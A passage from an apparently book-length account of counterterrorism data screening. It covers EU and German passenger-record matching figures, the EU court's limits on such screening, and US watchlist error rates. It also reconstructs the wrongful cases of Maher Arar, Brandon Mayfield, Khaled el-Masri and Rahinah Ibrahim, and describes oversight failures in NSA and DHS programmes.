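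The European Commission cited these figures as evidence that the system was well targeted and left nearly all travellers alone. The figures show that few passengers attract attention, but not how many of the 110 whom staff passed on were terrorists or serious criminals, so the precision of the whole process is unknown. The units could not work it out because police in some countries told them little about what happened after they received the names. Police forces cited confidentiality and unfinished investigations, and in one country they thought reporting back would break data protection law. The FBI's records had the same gap when it did not require field offices to report on the NSA's leads.

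Germany has published more figures. Those for 2019 and 2020 below come from Site36's *Passenger data at German police* (2021), which reports an answer from the interior ministry. The 2022 figures come from a paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and the 2024 figures come from the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*.

| Year | Automated matches with police databases | Matches that reviewers confirmed | Share confirmed |
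|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 111,588 | 1,960 | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 78,179 | 5,347 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 441,608 | 87,845 | 20% |
| 2024 | 207,409 | about 90,000 | 43% |

Most of the rejected matches were mistaken identities or duplicates. According to Site36, similar names caused many of them, and bookings often lacked a date of birth that could have told two people apart. In 2022 reviewers had to check about 1,200 matches a day, and the BKA had already borrowed staff from the federal police and customs to help.

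The improvement since 2019 is large. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of records that airlines sent rose from 424 million to 548 million, yet automated matches fell by more than half and the number that reviewers confirmed hardly changed. This supports the view that better data and matching can remove many false connections caused by mistaken identity. Nobody counts the wanted people that matching misses, so these figures do not show whether the stricter matching missed more of them.

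A confirmed match means only that the passenger is the person on the police list. In 2020 officers met 3,593 of the confirmed passengers at the airport. In 2,352 of these cases, an authority wanted only to find out where the person lived. Another 460 passengers were subject to arrest requests, three were refused entry, and 321 faced an open check or a search. The remaining 457 were under covert observation, which the police call a "discreet check".

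If an arrest request counts as success, 460 of the 78,179 automated matches in 2020 succeeded, or about one in 170. For 2024, heise online's *BKA* reports 1,525 arrests, which is one for every 136 database matches and about one for every 59 that reviewers confirmed. These rates are much higher than any search for unknown terrorists has achieved, but they cover people wanted for any reason, and the counts do not show how many of those arrested were terrorism suspects. Site36 reports that the police also use the data to track irregular entry into the country, although the law does not provide for this.

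The rules about suspicious travel produced 6,831 matches in 2024, according to heise online, about one for every thirty database matches. Such rules can work, at least for common crimes such as smuggling, which, like payment-card fraud, happens often enough to learn from. The European Commission describes a passenger, previously unknown to the police, who was arrested with four kilograms of heroin because his booking fitted a rule written after other smugglers were arrested.

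The Commission also describes a rule that picked out a traveller who might have been heading for a terrorist training camp. His travel history showed repeated trips to the same place and attempts to hide the final destination, and investigators later confirmed that he belonged to a violent extremist organisation. In this case a pattern-based search did find a terrorism suspect, but the Commission does not say how many innocent travellers fitted the same rule.

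The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, made a similar objection. The Commission had offered thirteen case studies without detailing their circumstances, and the Board did not think they could establish in general that the screening was necessary and proportionate.

### What the Court of Justice allowed

Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme, and the country's constitutional court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In June 2022 the EU court left the directive in force but limited governments to what is "strictly necessary", according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Governments may not screen flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The crimes they search for must have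 at least an indirect link with air travel, according to EU Reporter. In principle they may keep data on passengers from outside the EU for no longer than six months, according to *Court ruling on passenger data*, a statement by Patrick Breyer, a Member of the European Parliament who opposed the scheme. The directive had allowed five years.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems, which use machine learning, for this screening. The directive calls for criteria that officials set in advance, but these systems can change their criteria as new bookings arrive. Reviewers would also struggle to check the results, because a high score alone doesn't show why a passenger was flagged. If reviewers know that a passenger paid cash for a smuggling route, they can judge whether there is an innocent explanation. Patrick Breyer reads the ruling as a ban on "black box" algorithms that assign risk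 values.

The case is less clear for a program that developers train once and then leave unchanged, as the NSA did with the random forest in its SKYNET test. Such a program would not rewrite its own criteria, but a reviewer would hardly find the combined votes of hundreds of decision trees easier to follow.

Screening has continued to grow since the judgment. In 2024 Germany processed the data of about 90% of its air passengers, some 153 million people. heise online's *Council agrees* reports that the EU has also adopted rules for combining booking data with advance passenger information, the basic identity data that airlines collect at check-in. Birth dates from that source should help reviewers tell apart people with the same name, but they will not help with passengers whom a rule flags for how they travel. According to the European Commission's web page *Passenger name record (PNR)*,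 an evaluation of the directive was under way in 2026.

### American watchlists

In the United States, the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center has kept a single watchlist since 2004. Airlines, consulates and border officers check names against parts of it, including the No Fly list. When they cannot tell whether a traveller is the person on the list, they ask the Center.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006). Between December 2003 and January 2006, agencies sent the Center tens of thousands of names, and about half belonged to someone other than the person on the watch list. Precision was therefore about 50% at this stage. It must have been lower for the software's matches as a whole, because airlines and border officers had already cleared an uncounted number of people by comparing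 birth dates and other details.

The software was deliberately set to match names loosely, to allow for misspellings and different transcriptions. Each additional spelling it accepts also matches more people who are not on the list. Agencies accepted that travellers with similar names would be wrongly matched, because they wanted to avoid missing a terrorist.

A name can correctly match a watchlist entry that was itself a mistake. In 2005 the Center finished reviewing 112 complaints referred by other agencies and removed 31 people whom the government had listed by mistake. This 28% rate does not apply to the whole list, because most people on a watchlist do not complain, and those who do are more likely to have been listed wrongly. The removals do show that some correct name matches led to innocent people, so the real precision is even further below a half.

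Auditors from the Justice Department's inspector general also found that people were missing from the list. Route Fifty's *Watch list hobbled by data errors* (2007) reports that when the Center's staff checked 564 records by hand, they found eight people who should have been on the consolidated list and were not. The auditors called even one such omission "a serious matter". The Center's leaders had known since it opened that much of its data was unreliable. One of the databases it received early on had no field for a person's sex.

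Adding the missing people to the list is clearly right, but each new name also matches everyone who shares it. A second GAO audit, *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2007), identified opportunities to close gaps in screening and expand the use of the list. More checks would catch more listed people but, at the same rate of error, would also stop more travellers by mistake.

US Customs and Border Protection also runs the Automated Targeting System, which, like the European units, compares travellers' records with watchlists and with rules about suspicious travel. The Center's count of misidentifications covers name matches, so it doesn't show how often those rules flag innocent people.

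### Only a closer look

Agencies defend all this screening by arguing that a match leads only to a closer look. The European Commission makes this argument for the directive, which forbids basing any decision that seriously affects a passenger on automated processing alone.

How reassuring this is depends on when staff review the match. European airlines send booking data 24 to 48 hours before departure, so staff can reject a false match at a desk while the passenger is still at home. In 2019 they cleared about four-fifths of flagged passengers this way. Most of those people presumably never learned of it, so the agencies' reply is largely true for them.

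In the United States, officials often checked matches while the traveller waited. GAO found that people whom the software had mistaken for someone else faced delays, intensive questioning and searches. Some missed flights, and others could not use self-service check-in. GAO also listed refusal at the border as a possible result. It stressed that the people misidentified were probably a small fraction of the hundreds of millions screened each year, but the same people could be misidentified repeatedly because their names did not change.

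Travellers whom the software wrongly matched to the watch list could not ask the government to remove them, since they were not on it. More than 30,000 airline passengers asked the Transportation Security Administration to clear their names, according to American City & County's *Thousands wrongly on terror watch list*. The agency kept a list of cleared people for airlines to consult, but misidentified travellers had to give the government more personal information to get on it. In February 2006 the border agency began marking its own records so that officers would not repeat checks on people they had already cleared unless new information came in.

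German police investigated the people matched in 2001 mostly without their knowledge, and their names stayed in the BKA's sleeper database until June 2003. The Düsseldorf police wrote to the roughly 11,000 people they had checked, explaining what data they had collected and when they would delete it. Thousands of students learned from these letters that the police had checked them in a search for terrorists.

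Discreet checks can also spread suspicion to other people. Site36 explains that when a person under covert observation flies, the police tell the investigating authority the route and who is travelling with them. A colleague or cousin in the next seat then enters the file as a contact of the suspect. That contact may be entirely innocent, even though the match that identified the suspect was correct.

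Reviewers in all these systems mainly checked identity. Hundreds of thousands of times, they found that a passenger only shared a name with someone on the list, but they were much less able to judge whether the listed person belonged there. For example, an FBI agent filled in a form wrongly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly list. When she tried to board a plane in 2005, comparing her birth date with the entry would only have confirmed the match.

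## How innocent people came to be linked to terrorism

Judges and official inquiries have reconstructed Rahinah Ibrahim's case and three others in which agencies treated an innocent person as a terrorist.

These four cases are on record because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often such mistakes happen. The GAO's counts of misidentified travellers are a better guide. In all four, people chose what to believe and whom to detain, though a computer search helped to start the case against Brandon Mayfield.

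### Maher Arar

On October 12, 2001, police in Ottawa were watching Abdullah Almalki, whom they suspected of working with al-Qaeda. They saw him meet Maher Arar, an engineer with Canadian and Syrian citizenship, at Mango's Café and walk with him in the rain for 20 minutes, talking. Officers then got a copy of Arar's rental application from the company that managed his building and found that he had named Almalki as his emergency contact.

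Five years later, the Arar Commission, a public inquiry led by the judge Dennis O'Connor, published its *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006). The report accepted that the police had good reason to find out more about Arar. The first link was accurate, since the two men did know each other, but it showed only that Arar had direct contact with a man who had never been charged with anything. Project A-O Canada, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) unit in charge, regarded Arar as a "person of interest" who might be a useful witness, and never as a suspect.

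In late October a police unit wrote to American customs, asking it to look out for Arar and his wife, Monia Mazigh, and describing them as "Islamic Extremist individuals suspected of being linked to the Al Qaeda terrorist movement". The police knew nothing about the couple's religious views, and knew only that Mazigh was married to Arar. One of the officers who signed the letter told the Commission that putting the word "suspected" earlier in the sentence would have fixed the problem. The Commission disagreed, because the police had no grounds to suspect the couple of being extremists either. The officers also blamed a lack of time.

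About two weeks after the café meeting, an innocent contact had become a false accusation, which soon spread. American customs entered the lookouts in a system open to more than 30,000 officials. In April 2002 the unit gave American agencies its entire case database on three CDs, including the letter. RCMP rules required officers to screen such material for relevance and reliability and to attach caveats, which are written conditions on how the recipient may use it, but the unit did neither. Its managers had understood from instructions passed on by word of mouth after September 11 that "caveats were down", but the senior officers at headquarters denied intending this.

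The smaller errors in the files also made Arar look worse. Almalki's brother had told officers he was not sure whether the two men did business together, but they wrote in their notes that he had confirmed it. According to a report on the café meeting, Arar had travelled from Quebec to attend it, but he had not. The unit told the Americans that he had refused an interview, when he had agreed to one on conditions set by his lawyer. It also put him in a diagram titled "Bin Laden's Associates: Al Qaeda Organization in Ottawa".

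The Canadian government argued that the Americans could see how little Arar mattered, because only 94 of the 25,000 documents they received mentioned him. The Arar Commission replied that the interest in him came from his link to Almalki, so anything that raised suspicion of Almalki also raised suspicion of Arar. Jensen and colleagues had built the same effect into their program by averaging each person's score with their neighbours' scores.

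American officers detained Arar on September 26, 2002, at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York, where he was changing planes on his way to Montreal. The RCMP faxed the FBI questions for him, and the fax contained more errors. The RCMP wrongly placed him near Washington on September 11, 2001, and wrote that he had suddenly left Canada soon after declining an interview, when he had left five months later.

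On October 3 the CIA sent the RCMP seven questions of its own and described Arar as an al-Qaeda operative. According to an Arar Commission addendum, released in 2007 with the approval of Canada's Federal Court, Staff Sergeant Callaghan wondered whether the Americans knew something from Arar's time working for a company in Boston. Superintendent Pilgrim assumed that they could support the claim "on some level". Neither seems to have considered that the claim might have come from the RCMP's own files.

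The unit answered the next day that "a link analysis has yet to be completed" and that it was "unable to indicate links to al-Qaida". The answer was accurate but did not withdraw any of the earlier descriptions. On October 7 an FBI official asked again, and a Canadian officer replied that they could not link Arar to al-Qaeda "other than through Almalki". The same day, a regional director of the US immigration service ordered Arar's removal as a member of al-Qaeda.

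The Commission thought it very likely that the Americans had relied on the Canadian material, but could not prove it because the United States refused to give evidence and kept part of the removal order secret. The published part is based on Arar's admitted dealings with Almalki, including the walk in the rain, and on his acquaintance with Ahmad El Maati, another suspect. The RCMP had already told the Americans about the walk and both associations. The Americans never gave Canada any evidence of their own that came close to showing a link with al-Qaeda, and the Commission found it hard to see why they would have withheld such evidence if they had it.

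On October 8 American officials flew Arar to Jordan, and he was then driven to Syria. Syrian military intelligence tortured him and kept him for more than ten months in a cell six feet long and three feet wide. In November it gave Canada's ambassador a summary of a statement in which Arar admitted attending a training camp in Afghanistan in 1993. The foreign ministry passed the summary to the RCMP and to CSIS, Canada's security intelligence service, without warning them that it was probably the product of torture. At least one RCMP officer then cited the admission as a reason not to confirm to Arar's lawyer that Arar was not a suspect. By April 2003 a briefing note for the head of the RCMP stated that Arar had "volunteered" the admission.

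CSIS officers who visited Damascus in November 2002 reported that the Syrians appeared to regard the case as a nuisance.

The RCMP also used a confession from El Maati, who had told Syrian military intelligence in November 2001 that he had agreed to explode a truck bomb on Parliament Hill. He later said he had spoken under extreme coercion. In a September 2002 application for a telephone warrant, the RCMP told a judge that it had corroborated much of the confession, but did not mention Syria's record of torture. It also said that El Maati had appeared to be in good physical condition when Canadian officials saw him, without explaining that this was nine months after he confessed. A prisoner under torture can give true details about his journeys and friends while inventing a plot, so checking some details does not confirm the rest.

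Syria released Arar in October 2003 for reasons the Commission could not establish. Unnamed Canadian officials then told journalists that he had admitted to terrorist links. After calling more than 70 officials and obtaining some 21,500 documents, the Commission found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or was a threat to Canada.

### Brandon Mayfield

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to other countries through Interpol. An FBI computer compared it with millions of prints on file and listed 20 possible matches. The fourth belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon.

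An FBI examiner compared the two prints by eye, decided that they matched and, as was normal practice, did not check the remaining candidates. A second examiner, who knew of this decision, confirmed it, and the head of the unit agreed.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, explains why searching a fingerprint database is risky. The program lists prints whose ridges end or split in a similar arrangement. The list should include the right person if he is on file, but it will also include the people whose prints look most like his. In the Mayfield case the right person was not on file, so the list contained only other people with similar prints.

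A larger database makes such resemblances more likely. Suppose only one finger in 50 million would look as much like the Madrid print as Mayfield's did. Detectives comparing the print with the fingers of ten suspects would almost never find such a resemblance, but a search of 100 million fingers should find two. The inspector general found no systematic study of how rare such resemblances are.

The examiners first found as many as ten points of agreement. They then used Mayfield's clear print to interpret blurred marks in the Madrid print, which raised the count to at least 15, but some of the added features were not really there. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield's at all, and the examiners attributed it to a second touch by another finger or another person. Under FBI rules, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out a match. The inspector general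 thought each of their explanations plausible on its own but found that the match depended on too many of them.

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. It learned that he was a Muslim, had married an Egyptian immigrant, had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case and had contacts with suspected terrorists. None of this connected him to the Madrid bombings. Similar facts were probably true of other Muslims in Portland, and there was no reason to suspect most of them. The facts about Mayfield seemed significant only because the FBI already believed it had his fingerprint.

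On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, without first finding out why, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". They had known nothing about Mayfield when they made the match, but by then they knew about his religion and his client. One admitted that if the print had seemed to belong to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have rechecked the match more sceptically.

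The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that the laboratory stuck to its identification mainly because the fingerprints closely resembled each other and the laboratory was confident in its own examiners. The office thought that Mayfield's religion, his client and other facts from the investigation had also contributed to the laboratory's reluctance to reconsider.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness, meaning someone whose evidence a court needs. Reporters had begun asking about an American suspect, and the FBI feared that he would flee or destroy evidence. On May 19 an independent expert appointed by the court agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The same day the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

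Some members of an international panel that reviewed the error blamed too much faith in the computer. The inspector general was not persuaded, because the first examiner had run searches on at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. The program found a print that was similar by coincidence, and the examiners were certain it matched. The court's expert agreed with them, which suggests that pressure from colleagues was not the main cause. That agreement added little evidence against Mayfield, since the expert was looking at the same two misleadingly similar prints.

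### Khaled el-Masri

Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese origin, boarded a bus in Germany on December 31, 2003. Police in Macedonia held him in a hotel in Skopje for 23 days and questioned him about alleged links to terrorist organisations. They then handed him over to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan and held him in a secret prison until May 2004. He said he was beaten and threatened there.

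The usual explanation is that the CIA confused Khaled El-Masri's name with that of an al-Qaeda suspect. The UK Human Rights Blog (2012), summarising the judgment in his case, also concluded that mistaken identity appeared to have caused the episode. If so, this was a failure of entity resolution, and unlike Arar, El-Masri had no real contact with a suspect that could explain the error. His date of birth and his address in Ulm could have distinguished him from another man with the same name, had anyone compared them before the flight.

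The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided El-Masri's case in *El-Masri v. The Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012). Because the defendant was Macedonia, the judges ruled on what that country had done to him, not on how the CIA had come to suspect him. According to the Council of Europe's *ECHR rendition judgment* (2012), they held Macedonia responsible for his torture and ill-treatment, both on its own territory and after it handed him over to the CIA.

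It is hard to trace how the suspicion of El-Masri grew. The CIA may have treated his detention as grounds for suspicion while the Macedonian police treated the CIA's interest the same way, but nothing in the public account of the case establishes this. How the case ended is a little clearer, because the *El-Masri v The Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* judgment refers to press articles reporting that the US ambassador told the German authorities the CIA had wrongly imprisoned him.

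### Rahinah Ibrahim

FBI agent Kevin Kelley filled in the form about Ibrahim in 2004. Courthouse News reports that nobody has publicly explained his interest in her, though it may have been connected with an FBI "mosque outreach program" in the San Francisco area.

The form listed several screening databases, including the one used for the No Fly list. A Just Security article by an expert witness for Ibrahim explains that agents had to tick the databases in which a person should *not* appear. Kelley ticked the ones he wanted her in, so he put her on the No Fly list by mistake and kept her off the lists he had intended. According to Techdirt's *Court Says FBI Agent's Wrong Checkmark Put Woman On No Fly List* (2014), he learned of the mistake only when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath, about nine years later.

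The woman was put on the No Fly list because an FBI agent filled out a form incorrectly. The case therefore fits neither of the usual kinds of false connection, in which someone is mistaken for another person or linked to terrorism through a contact. The databases recorded the error as if it were a deliberate decision, so an airline clerk or consular officer who saw her name could not tell that the agent had meant something else. Every database that took its data from the form, directly or through another list, contained the same error, so comparing two of them would not have revealed it.

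According to Techdirt, the mistake kept her out of the United States for a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *‘No Fly List’ ruling unsealed* reports that the government also wrongly listed her daughter, who was trying to travel to San Francisco for her mother's court hearing.

Ibrahim sued in 2006. The government conceded at trial that she was not a threat to national security, and in January 2014 Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in her favour. In his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief*, he called the agent's mistake "monumental" and the start of all her problems.

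### One link, counted several times

Arar's case shows most clearly how agencies can mistake repetitions of a claim for confirmation of it. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the people who come to an agency's attention is a terrorist, and that a certain kind of report is ten times as likely to concern a terrorist as an innocent person. Three such reports from independent sources raise the chance that their subject is a terrorist to about one in 11. If all three repeat a single source, they count as only one report, and the chance is about one in 1,000. An analyst who cannot see where the reports came from may use the wrong estimate without noticing.

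A claim also loses its qualifications as agencies pass it on. RCMP officers thought Arar was a possible witness, but they described him in a letter as an extremist. The CIA then described him in a fax as an al-Qaeda operative, and this came back to the RCMP as though it were new information. The Arar Commission observed that inaccurate information seems to gain credibility with repetition.

The other common error, which a single agency can make, is interpreting new evidence to fit the first link. The examiners in Mayfield's case interpreted marks on a fingerprint this way, and the agents who followed him could do the same with his clients and friends. Arar's move to Tunisia looked like flight to people who already suspected him. Such evidence is useful only if it is more common among terrorists than among innocent people, and few people who move abroad or represent an unpopular client are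 terrorists.

| Person | Kind of error in the first link | What ended it | Time from first link to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maher Arar | Innocent contact, soon mislabelled | Public inquiry | About five years |
| Brandon Mayfield | Mistaken identity | Spanish police found the print's owner | About nine weeks |
| Khaled el-Masri | Apparently mistaken identity | Release by the CIA | About five months |
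| Rahinah Ibrahim | Wrongly completed form | Federal court | More than nine years |

Mayfield's ordeal was the shortest, largely because the Spanish police had the original evidence and judged it for themselves. They also looked for a better match, and finding Daoud settled the question. Nobody could have cleared Arar or Ibrahim this way, because there was no other person whom the claim against them really described. Someone had to examine the claim itself, and most of the people who could do so had passed it on.

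Both inquiries suggested ways to keep a first link from biasing later judgments. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General wanted FBI examiners to write down what they saw in a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's, and wanted some second examiners to work without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. The Arar Commission recommended that Canadian agencies assess the reliability of information from countries with poor human rights records and include the assessment when they share the information. It thought proper screening would have prevented most, if not all, of the errors about Arar. But screening would not have helped Ibrahim unless someone had asked Kelley what he meant.

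Correcting a record does not correct the copies already made of it. The RCMP never withdrew its letter about Arar and Mazigh, even after telling the Americans that it could not link Arar to al-Qaeda. Judge Alsup seems to have had this problem in mind when he ordered the government to remove or correct the mistaken 2004 entry in all its lists and records, and to certify that it had done so in "every single government watchlist and database" (quoted in Papers, Please!, 2014).

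## How oversight of these programmes failed

One judge cleared Maher Arar and another cleared Rahinah Ibrahim. Government lawyers, inspectors general, a secret court and congressional committees were supposed to catch the search programmes' mistakes much earlier, but in several American programmes they did not learn what the agencies were doing until a year or more after it began.

### One lawyer for Stellar Wind

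David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, drafted the first authorisation for Stellar Wind, and President Bush signed it on October 4, 2001. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified it as lawful the day he was first told about the programme.

Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advise the government on what the law allows, and they normally check one another's opinions. John Yoo worked alone on Stellar Wind, and his supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know the programme existed. Yoo's first opinion supporting it is dated November 2, four weeks after the president authorised the programme. He noted in the opinion that it had not gone through the usual editing and review because of the secrecy and the lack of time.

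The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires a court's approval for this kind of interception inside the United States. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, argued that Congress had not clearly meant the law to bind the president in matters of national security. A 2009 review by the inspectors general of the five agencies involved found that he had left out a section of the law that allows interception without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. He had also left out *Youngstown*, the leading Supreme Court decision on the limits of a president's wartime powers, and had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

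Other lawyers saw the problems soon after they were allowed to review the programme. Yoo left in May 2003, and by August his successor on the programme, Patrick Philbin, had told Ashcroft that the legal analysis was faulty. Jack Goldsmith, who took charge of the Office of Legal Counsel that autumn, agreed. In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the programme. Two White House officials went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign instead, but he also refused. The president renewed the programme the next day, relying on his own counsel. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, all considered resigning. Within a week the president agreed to change the programme and stop some of its activities.

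The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found that the lack of review had contributed to a legal analysis that was, at a minimum, "factually flawed". Between July 2004 and January 2007, the government brought the programme in stages under orders of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

The same secrecy kept out other people who might have checked the programme. The NSA's own inspector general first learned of it in August 2002. According to the agency's general counsel, the president had not allowed anyone to tell him sooner. Until January 2006 only one judge of the surveillance court at a time knew about it, although the NSA's leads were appearing in applications for warrants that other judges might decide. James Baker, the Justice Department official who handled these applications, had to ask his staff to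 change the documents without explaining why. No lawyer responsible for terrorism prosecutions knew of the programme until mid-2004, so none could tell before then whether the NSA had collected anything that the government was obliged to show a defendant. The Justice Department's inspector general recommended that the department consider re-examining old cases.

Once the NSA's inspector general had access, his office carried out ten reviews and three investigations and found no intentional misuse. In 2005 it discovered that the numbers and addresses under interception did not match those that managers had approved. Some had stayed under interception after their approval ended, and others were there because of typing errors. In 2006 it checked a random sample of the American phone numbers and e-mail addresses whose contents the NSA was intercepting. It concluded with 95% confidence that at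 least 95% of them were linked to al-Qaeda, its associates or international terrorist threats inside the United States.

The FBI found that only about one lead in 83 was significant, but it was measuring something different. It looked at what came of the numbers the NSA passed on, while the NSA's reviewers checked whether the numbers the agency was listening to met the president's criteria. Those criteria required a link to terrorism but not proof of involvement, so someone like Daniel, the unwitting housemate in the earlier example, might well have met them.

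The public learned these things slowly. In January 2016 the Justice Department released a fuller version of its Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) because the New York Times had sued for it.

### The NSA's alert list

When the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records in May 2006, it restricted how the NSA could search them. Analysts could start a search only from a number for which they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning specific facts that linked it to one of the terrorist groups named in the order. The rule protected innocent people by keeping analysts from starting with a badly chosen number.

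The NSA had already built a system that worked differently. Its software compared each day's new phone records with an "alert list" of numbers and told counterterrorism staff about any match. The list contained every number, foreign or American, that interested the analysts who tracked the groups. After the court's order, the agency changed the system so that analysts could examine a number's contacts only if the number met the court's standard, but the daily comparison still used the whole list.

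On January 15, 2009, the NSA's alert list held 17,835 phone numbers. Only 1,935 of them, or 11%, met the required standard of reasonable, articulable suspicion, according to an order Judge Reggie Walton issued on March 2 (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009).

For more than two years the government gave the court an inaccurate description of the list. In August 2006 it reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard, and it repeated a similar description in each report until December 2008. The NSA lawyer who wrote the first draft had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The agency later explained that its lawyers and intelligence staff had used the same terms to mean different things, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

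The government also said that some staff thought the rule applied only to "archived" records. Walton replied that this reading "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and so could have decided when to obey the rule. In the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the government acknowledged that its descriptions had been inaccurate.

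There were other breaches besides the alert list. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the court-controlled records without knowing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately, but two analysts still used 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. In February 2009 the NSA found that another of its tools had been running unapproved numbers against the records since May 2006.

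Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". He let the agency go on collecting the records, because the government kept insisting that they were vital, but he barred analysts from searching them unless he approved each search. The only exception was for an imminent threat to someone's life, and the government then had to tell the court by five o'clock on the next business day. Before he would consider lifting the ban, he wanted a full technical review of the system, proof that the repairs worked, and a sworn statement from the FBI director on how useful the records were.

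By October 30, 2009, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online collection of court cases, Walton was again allowing authorised analysts to search the records and share the results with trained colleagues.

The analysts' unapproved searches were more likely to reach innocent people than the alert list violations were, because the purpose of such a search is to follow contacts. A match on the alert list showed staff that an unapproved number had appeared in the records, but they were not supposed to trace its contacts from there. Walton's order dealt with the searches but did not trace what happened to anyone they turned up.

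He said the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program", and that he no longer had confidence that the government was doing so. To its credit, the Justice Department had itself reported the alert list to the court. But the judges had repeatedly renewed their approval on the basis of a false description, and they had no way to inspect the software themselves.

### Real people in ADVISE's tests

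In early 2003 the research arm of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began developing a link-analysis tool called ADVISE, short for Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight and Semantic Enhancement. It took in records from many databases, joined those that referred to the same thing, and charted the connections among people, organisations and events. According to the DHS Privacy Office's *ADVISE Report* (2007), it joined records by exact match, so it could make the usual mistakes of entity resolution.

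A laboratory at Johns Hopkins University tested ADVISE on invented people, but other tests used real records. In July 2005 researchers demonstrated it to Immigration and Customs Enforcement by displaying foreign students associated with more than one driver's licence. A student might have appeared simply because they had moved to another state. The agency had supplied data from up to eight sources, including the No Fly list and a register of visitors from "special interest" countries. Neither the agency nor the researchers could later say which of these sources the demonstration had used.

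Researchers loaded more than 3.6 million shipping records for another test, which was meant to help customs officers spot unusual cargo. They erased the drives when the work ended, so nobody could tell whether the records had named individuals.

Federal law requires agencies to assess a system's effect on privacy before using it to handle personal data. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *ADVISE Could Support Intelligence Analysis More Effectively* (2007) identified three pilot systems that began running on real data in late 2004 and early 2005. Their managers took the first step towards a privacy assessment one to two years later. They said privacy officials had told them they needed to do nothing in the early stages, and they believed the offices that owned the data were responsible. The department's Privacy Office had opened in 2003 with a chief and one assistant, and it concentrated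 on projects with a formal business case, which ADVISE never had.

In July 2006 the Privacy Office told Congress that the ADVISE tool did not by itself perform data mining, though it might if someone loaded live data. The office did not know that the pilots had been running on live data for at least 18 months.

In February 2007 the GAO's *Data Mining* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had not yet dealt with the main privacy risks of ADVISE. The researchers shut down the pilots in March because of privacy complaints. The department had promised to resume them once it finished its privacy reviews, but in September a spokesman announced that it was dropping the project, whose budget had reached about $42 million. According to the Deseret News' *Data mining tool scrapped after concerns over privacy*, he said that commercial products now did similar work and cost much less to maintain.

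The tests probably did little direct harm. The Privacy Office found that all the personal data came from collections that the government had publicly announced where the law required it, and that nobody had made operational decisions based on the demonstrations. The department intended ADVISE mainly for intelligence analysts, but they hardly used it. Only one or two of them had access at any time, and by March 2007 their version held seven data sets instead of the planned fifteen.

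The poor records are more worrying. The department's inspector general and its Privacy Office, reporting within weeks of each other, disagreed about what had happened. The inspector general counted a biodefence system as one of the running pilots, while the Privacy Office found that only a planned later version would use ADVISE. An unnamed senior official, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system*, said of the personal data: "We have no idea what information or how much was used." Without that information, nobody could check the connections the tool had drawn.

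The episode had some effect on later research. By the end of 2007, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was telling reporters that its separate work on data visualization used only fake records, according to Route Fifty's *Despite controversy, DHS continues use of data mining* (2007).

### Total Information Awareness after 2003

Congress appeared to stop Total Information Awareness outright when lawmakers completed a bill that withdrew the programme's funding. "The lights are out," Senator Ron Wyden said at the time in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

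The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, includes a section that bars any spending on the programme but exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. Lawmakers described these tools only in a classified annex. A further passage, reproduced by the legal news site beSpacific, limits their use to military operations abroad and to intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who are not American citizens.

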